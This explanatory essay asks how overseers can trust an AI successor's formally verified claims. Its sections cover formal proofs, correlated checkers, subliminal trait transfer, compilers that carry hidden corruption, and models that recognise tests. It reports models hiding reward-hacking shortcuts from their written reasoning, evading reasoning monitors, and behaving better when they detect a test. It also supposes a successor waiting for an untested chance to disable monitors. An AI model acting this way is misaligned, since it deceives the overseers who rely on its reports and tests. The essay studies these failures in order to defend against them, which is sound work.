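Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis tested the same approach on a theorem that nobody had proved before. On 20 November 2026 he released 17 million lines of Lean that he had written with Claude, along with a four-page note instead of a paper. He explained that he had not yet mastered the large body of mathematics around the argument. According to Fukui, dozens of people had rebuilt the proof on their own machines within a day, and several independent kernels had accepted it. The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified that it met all four of Buzzard's criteria, so people knew the theorem was true before anyone could explain why.

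A critic named Nielsen then objected that one condition in the code, which was supposed to express a geometric property, was defined as "True", so everything satisfied it. Nielsen concluded that the code contained no proof of the Riemann hypothesis. For *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, Schiller (2026) spent 52 hours compiling all 175,187 files and traced the condition through the proof. Schiller confirmed that the condition was always true but rejected Nielsen's conclusion.

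Schiller gives the example of a certificate with two parts, a proof of "True" and a proof that 5 = 2 + 3. Someone who uses the certificate to prove that 5 = 2 + 3 needs only the second part, but the first doesn't make the conclusion any less certain. In the same way, an empty step inside Alpöge's proof can't weaken the theorem, because the kernel checks that the final statement follows from the axioms, whatever the steps in between mean. The final statement is Mathlib's own version of the Riemann hypothesis, which says that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

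If the laboratory's statement itself contains an empty definition, such as the millisecond definition of "blocked", the theorem is worthless however good its proof is. People who check B's formal proof should therefore spend nearly all their time on the statement and its definitions, even if some steps in the proof look absurd.

### When the written proof and the formal proof differ

AI systems often supply a proof in ordinary language together with a formal one. It is tempting to read the first and rely on the second, but Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show why a checked formal proof need not vouch for the written one. They begin with this theorem:

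if p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, then p(x) ≥ 0 for every x ≥ −1

They wrote a deliberately bad proof claiming that p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)² and that neither factor can be negative. At x = 0 this formula gives −1, although p(0) is 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), in which neither factor is negative when x ≥ −1. When they asked ChatGPT to turn their argument into Lean, it used the correct factorisation and produced a valid proof. The theorem is true and Lean checked it, but the written proof is still wrong.

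This happens because people usually have the AI system draft a formal proof, using the written one as a guide, and revise it until Lean accepts it. Nothing in that process tests whether the formal proof follows the written argument. If the written argument contains a mistake, the system has to depart from it to succeed.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in a finite time. One lemma in OpenAI's paper limits the size of an output function's derivatives in terms of an input function's derivatives. To control the first m derivatives of the output, the written lemma needs m + 4 derivatives of the input, but the closest result in the Lean code needs m + 5 and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere, the paper and the code differ in both the bound and how they derive it.

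The theorem is proved either way, and Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. The differences matter to anyone who wants to use something other than the main theorem. A mathematician who borrows the lemma with m + 4 derivatives relies on a result that the cited code doesn't establish. The laboratory's staff would run a similar risk if they relied on B's written explanation of the new monitor to modify it, because B's formal proof would not cover the explanation.

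The paper also argues that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will stop. As with Rice's theorem, this doesn't rule out resolving a particular case, though Bastounis and colleagues found that comparing even one paper with its code was slow and delicate.

Results from a competition suggest that the gap is common. The Ramanujan Challenge, which ran in July and August 2026, set ten research-level problems in number theory, and most or all of the entrants used AI. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts graded the written proofs and the Lean code separately for eight of the problems. Among entries whose code left no gaps and added no axioms, the experts judged 58% of the code and 49% of the written proofs correct. Code missed the top grade if, for example, its definitions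 did not match the problem or it proved only part of the result. Among entries whose code had gaps or added axioms, the experts judged none of the code and 11% of the written proofs correct.

Only one expert graded each part, and the entrants chose which problems to attempt, so these percentages are rough. But about half of the written proofs were inadequate even when the Lean code looked complete. An overseer who checked only that the code compiled without gaps would have accepted many bad explanations and a lot of code that did not prove the required result.

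### What the Yang–Mills committee had to judge

Some theorems are hard even to state. Physicists use quantum Yang–Mills theory to describe the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and mathematicians had long wanted a proof that the theory exists as a precise mathematical object. OpenAI produced a formal proof in October 2026 and gave it to a committee of five experts chaired by the physicist David Gross.

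Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said in a statement on 3 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, that they were checking whether the definitions and statements in the Lean code were the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the code matched the informal account.

The check was necessary. On 25 November Douglas and colleagues reported that the theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory in question was Yang–Mills theory. To take a general example, a theory in which particles never interact can satisfy the usual axioms for a quantum field theory. A theorem that some theory satisfies those axioms could therefore be correct without being about the strong nuclear force. The committee devised its own stronger tests, and OpenAI's construction passed them.

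The committee believes that computer checking settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is whether the proved theorem is the one OpenAI announced. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction, an omission that computer checking could not have revealed.

These five people were among the world's leading experts on the theory. Few overseers will have such a committee for each claim a successor makes, and many claims have no standard definition to compare with. Physicists had decades to agree on what should count as a Yang–Mills theory, but the laboratory would have to decide for itself what counts as blocking an action.

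### A checked claim from an unchecked reasoner

The laboratory can borrow the committee's method. It should write the formal statement itself, or at least have its own staff write a second version and ask B to prove that one too. It should also ask for proofs of some simple facts that would be false if a definition were wrong. For example, B could try to prove that the old monitor blocks a particular action it blocked last year. Under the millisecond definition this is false, so B would be unable to prove it, which would reveal the mistake.

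If several up-to-date kernels accept B's proof and the statement passes these tests, the laboratory can rely on the claim whether or not it trusts B. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the laboratory is relying on one checked conclusion, not on B's reasoning in general.

But the proof does little to show that B is a good reasoner. Suppose only one in a hundred of B's draft proofs is valid, and B keeps submitting drafts to Lean until one passes. If the drafts succeed or fail independently, B will have a valid proof within 300 attempts about 95% of the time. Every proof it hands over will be correct, and an overseer who saw only those proofs might think B never makes mistakes.

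No kernel checks B's other advice. If B adds in a covering note that the laboratory can now safely delete the old monitor, that claim comes from a system whose draft proofs fail 99 times in 100.

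## Whether trust survives many successors and training to pass tests

A successor's mistakes may follow a pattern, whereas mathematicians mostly make honest mistakes, and different people tend to make different ones. If the successor learned from its predecessor's output, it may have inherited the predecessor's faults. If the laboratory chose it because it passed the laboratory's tests, any remaining faults are likely to be ones those tests miss. Both problems could get worse as the chain of successors grows.

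### Adding repair to the compounding sum

The calculation that a long chain of successors almost certainly fails assumed that nobody ever repairs a fault. Suppose instead that the overseer finds and repairs each existing fault with probability r before every handover, and that the handover then introduces a new fault with probability p. If Fₙ is the expected number of faults after n handovers, then

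Fₙ₊₁ = (1 − r)Fₙ + p

If r is zero, the expected number grows by p at every handover. If r is constant and above zero, it levels off at p/r, where repairs keep pace with new faults. With p at 1%, the expected number of faults is:

| Chance of repair before each handover | After 10 handovers | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 1% | 0.096 | 0.63 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 0.065 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
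| 50% | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

Without repair, the thousandth successor is almost certain to have a fault. With a 50% chance of repair, it has at most a 2% chance of having one, even though about ten faults have entered the chain.

The expected number of faults can still keep growing if existing faults cause new ones. For instance, a builder with a false belief about testing may make further mistakes because of it. If each existing fault causes g new ones on average at every handover, the factor 1 − r becomes 1 − r + g, and the expected number grows without limit when g exceeds r. When r is 20% and g is 10%, the number levels off at 0.1. When g is 30%, it grows by about 10% per handover and passes 1,000 by the hundredth.

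Repair may also get harder as successors become more capable than their overseers. If r starts at 50% and halves at every handover, a fault present at the start has about a 29% chance of never being repaired. Faults that arrive later almost always survive, so they soon accumulate about as fast as they would without repair.

A good average repair rate can hide this problem. Suppose the overseer has a 50% chance of catching each of nine-tenths of new faults at every handover, and can never catch the rest. After 1,000 handovers, the chain will have an average of about one fault that the overseer can't catch and only about 0.02 that it can.

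The cumulative risk of disaster grows with each generation even when the number of faults is stable. In the 50% case, the expected number is only 0.02 at any time, but over 1,000 generations that adds up to 20 expected generations of exposure to a fault. If a fault has a 1% chance of causing an irreversible disaster in each generation it survives, the chance of at least one disaster is about 18%. Repair therefore protects people much better against harm they can undo than against harm they can't.

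### Why independent checkers fail together

An overseer can try to raise r by adding checkers, but they help much less if they all miss the same faults. Engineers once hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program and using the majority output.

Knight and Leveson tested that hope in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the project with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. After a program passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its answers with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

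The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the tests. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million tests. In fact, this happened on 1,255 tests, including two on which eight programs failed at once.

Some students had made the same mistake. A program can check whether three points lie on a line by working out the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found appeared in two or more programs, often from different universities. They suggest that ordinary testing may remove individual slips but leave the misconceptions that people share.

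The experiment used one small problem, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson did not know whether the result would extend to other programs. They concluded that voting may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it is useless.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why programs that people write independently need not fail independently. Let θ(x) be the difficulty of input x, meaning the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on it. Two programs written separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

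P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

If the programs failed independently, the probability that they fail together would be the square of the mean. They fail together more often than that unless every input is equally difficult, because only then is the variance zero.

Suppose two reviewers check the laboratory's recorded actions. On 99% of the actions neither makes a mistake, but on the other 1% each is wrong half the time. Each reviewer's overall error rate is 0.5%, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.0025% of actions, or one in 40,000. In fact, both are wrong on a quarter of the hard actions, which is 0.25% of all actions, or one in 400. The difference, 0.2475%, is the variance in error probability across actions. It arises because the reviewers find the same actions hard, even though neither influences the other.

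In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the average program failed on about 0.07% of tests. Squaring that rate gives the joint failure rate expected if two programs failed independently, which is about one in two million tests. Judging from their counts, a randomly chosen pair actually failed together on about 13 tests per million. By Eckhardt and Lee's formula, the variance in difficulty therefore accounts for about 96% of the joint failures.

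Language models have made extra programs easy to produce, and *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have begun generating many versions from one specification. If one model writes every version, the versions will probably fail together even more often than the students' programs did. The false Collatz disproof, which got past two of Lean's kernels, shows that a successor could also look for weaknesses that its checkers share.

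### What a successor can inherit

In "Subliminal Learning" (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an unexpected way for one model to pass a trait to another. They told a teacher model to love a particular animal and asked it to continue sequences of random numbers. They then trained a student model on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the teacher's, although its training data never mentioned animals.

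The effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. In Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller open model, Cloud and colleagues found it for only four animals. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that a student is also likely to inherit malicious traits from a teacher trained to have them, even after related examples are deleted. In the laboratory's case, staff could read every line A wrote for B's training and find nothing wrong.

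Later work has narrowed the conditions for the effect. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, it does not appear when teacher and student come from different base models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) makes the weaker claim that the effect is most consistent when they share a base model.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that subliminal learning depends on how developers train the student. LoRA saves compute by leaving a model's original weights unchanged and learning a small correction to them. The correction's rank limits how complex it can be. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen students on 10,000 number sequences, then asked each student for its favourite animal using 50 different phrasings, 100 times per phrasing. When the teacher loved wolves, the share of answers mentioning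 a wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at rank 32, but was 1.0% at rank 2 and 22.0% at rank 256. When they trained all of the model's weights instead, the effect disappeared.

The effect also depended on the system prompt, the instructions that a model reads before each conversation. Students trained at rank 8 with a prompt that called them ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9% of their answers when tested with the same prompt. They did so in 13.0% of answers when tested with no system prompt, and in 0.9% when tested with one that called them Qwen.

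Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to transmit behaviour. This makes the accidental spread of traits less worrying, but tests could still miss the traits that do spread. For example, a developer who tested the ChatGPT-prompted student under the Qwen prompt would have concluded that it was unusually indifferent to wolves. It is also unclear how far the conclusion applies to OpenAI's models, where the effect was reliable, because OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service trains them.

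No one yet knows whether such traits last through a long chain of successors. The experiments mostly involve one teacher and one student, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* lists persistence over several rounds as a question for future research. For now, an overseer should not treat reading the training data as a fix for inherited traits. Starting a successor from an unrelated base model looks more promising.

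### Checking a program from an untrusted builder

Programmers faced a similar problem long before language models. A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into machine code, which computers run. In his lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust" (1984), Ken Thompson described a corrupt compiler that detects when it is compiling a new version of itself and adds the corruption to the result. The source code can be clean, so nobody will find the problem by reading it, and every later compiler in the line will be corrupt too.

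David A. Wheeler proposed a remedy in "Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling" (2005). Suppose a suspect compiler came from compiling its own source code with itself.

1. Compile that source code with a second, unrelated compiler. The resulting program will contain different machine code from the suspect, but it should do the same job.
2. Use this new program to compile the same source code again.
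3. Compare the output with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

If the suspect is clean, it and the program from step 1 are two builds of the same compiler, so they should turn the same source code into identical machine code. If the suspect is corrupt, the comparison will show a difference unless the second compiler has added the same corruption. The second compiler can have other faults. The method requires compilers that always give the same output for the same input. Wheeler later applied it to GCC, a widely used compiler, using Intel's unrelated compiler as the second one.

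The laboratory could use Wheeler's method if A had built the compiler that turns the new monitor's source code into machine code. A match would show that the compiler corresponds to its source, but staff would still have to read the source to judge whether it was any good.

B itself is harder to check. People cannot read B's behaviour from its training code and data. If the laboratory trained another model with data from an unrelated teacher, the two models' weights would differ even if neither had a hidden fault. Staff could compare only the models' behaviour, so they would again be relying on behavioural tests.

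### How testing selects for what it misses

Suppose 20% of training runs have a hidden flaw, which affects every candidate model that the run produces. The laboratory's test passes 95% of sound candidates and 5% of flawed ones. If it tests one candidate from a run and the candidate passes, Bayes' rule gives

P(flawed | passed) = (0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 1.3%

Now suppose the laboratory tests up to 20 candidates from the same run and keeps the first that passes. If the results are independent, a flawed run has a 64% chance of producing a pass, because 1 − 0.95^20 is about 0.64. A sound run is practically certain to produce one. The probability becomes

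P(flawed | some candidate passed) ≈ (0.2 × 0.64) / (0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 14%

With up to 100 candidates the figure is about 20%, which is what the laboratory believed before it tested anything.

Discarding the record of failed candidates hides evidence that the accepted one may be flawed. An overseer who learns that two related candidates failed before the third passed should put the chance of a flaw at about 83%. One who hears only that the accepted candidate passed might put it at 1.3%. If the candidates came from unrelated runs, selecting the first to pass would leave the chance at 1.3%. An overseer should therefore ask how many related candidates failed before the accepted one.

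Training puts far more pressure on a test than this, because it adjusts a model in many small steps towards whatever raises the score. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small experimental run at Google in which developers accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way to score well without doing the task properly.

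According to Google's safety report, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% during training, while mentions of shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An overseer who counted only the mentions would have thought the training was working well.

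Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Written reasoning can also become misleading in other ways. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes open models trained with a common penalty for drifting too far from their original behaviour. Under that penalty, models learned to take shortcuts while their reasoning described an attempt to solve the problem.

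### Models that recognise tests

A successor that can tell tests from real work could behave well only in tests. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. The new model was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The two models scored similarly on most alignment tests, which Mowshowitz takes as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve.

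Independent testers had already run into this difficulty with GPT-6 Astra. The news site Forkast reported that Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, saw signs that the model recognised it was being tested in 41.1% of samples when it reasoned at length. According to the publication Transformer, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment either way.

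A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) looked for a difference by telling models, in one line added to a task that tempted them to cheat, that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days, used only one task for this comparison and calls the findings very tentative.

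Developers may unintentionally train models to recognise tests. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that a model mentioned alignment evaluations more often as its capabilities training continued. But training with rewards doesn't always make a model favour whatever its grader rewards. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce Apollo and OpenAI's finding of this effect but did not see it in the open model Olmo 3. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) introduced a method that may eventually explain such differences by measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

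A large number of tests can still provide little evidence if the successor recognises most of them. Suppose B would take a shortcut on 10% of real tasks but behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. Over 300 tests, B is practically certain to take a shortcut at least once if it recognises none of them, but has a 74% chance of a clean record if it recognises 99%. In the second case, the overseer cannot use 300 as the number of tests in the rule of three, because only about three of them showed how B behaves when it thinks the work is real.

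### How much better evidence restores

One reply is that overseers can stop announcing their tests. If the laboratory hid its planted holes in B's everyday work, B would have to review every monitor carefully to keep a good record. Staff could also give B the same task with and without a line saying it is a test, as peralice did. A large gap between the two results would show them how much to discount B's other results, though a model that already recognised the test without the line might show no gap.

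Unannounced tests work best for routine work, where a planted case can look exactly like a real one. It is much harder to stage a convincing opportunity for B to disable every monitor in the laboratory, and B might wait for a kind of opportunity no test had offered.

Examining a model's internal activity can also reveal traits that are invisible in the training data. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traced a trait that a student model inherited from its teacher to a single direction in the teacher's internal activity, meaning one pattern across its artificial neurons. When the researchers removed this pattern while the teacher was generating data, the student inherited almost none of the trait. When they added the pattern to a model with no special instructions, that model's students picked up the trait.

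But those researchers had given the teacher its trait themselves, so they knew what to look for and could compare the model with a version that lacked it. If nobody suspects a flaw in B, the laboratory has no version without the flaw to compare it with. And if the laboratory retrained B until an internal alarm stopped going off, B might only learn to keep the flaw in a form the alarm could not detect, much as Google's model stopped mentioning its shortcuts.

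Diverse checkers can help more than Eckhardt and Lee's formula suggests, because that formula assumes that both programs come from the same population. In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended it to two different ways of writing programs, with difficulties θ₁ and θ₂:

P(both fail) = (mean of θ₁) × (mean of θ₂) + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. If the two reviewers in the earlier example were each wrong about a different 1% of actions, they would never both be wrong about the same action, which is better than if their errors were independent. The laboratory should therefore choose checkers that tend to fail on different inputs. These could include a model from another developer, a formal proof, and people who try to get dangerous actions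 past the monitor, though even these could share a wrong definition of "block".

These measures can keep the repair rate up along a chain only if the overseer renews them as successors improve. People who have not seen B's training tests could write a fresh set of planted holes, which the laboratory could reserve for the final decision on B. If B failed, the laboratory could use the results to investigate, but it would need a new set before testing a retrained B, because reusing the old one would select for models that pass it.
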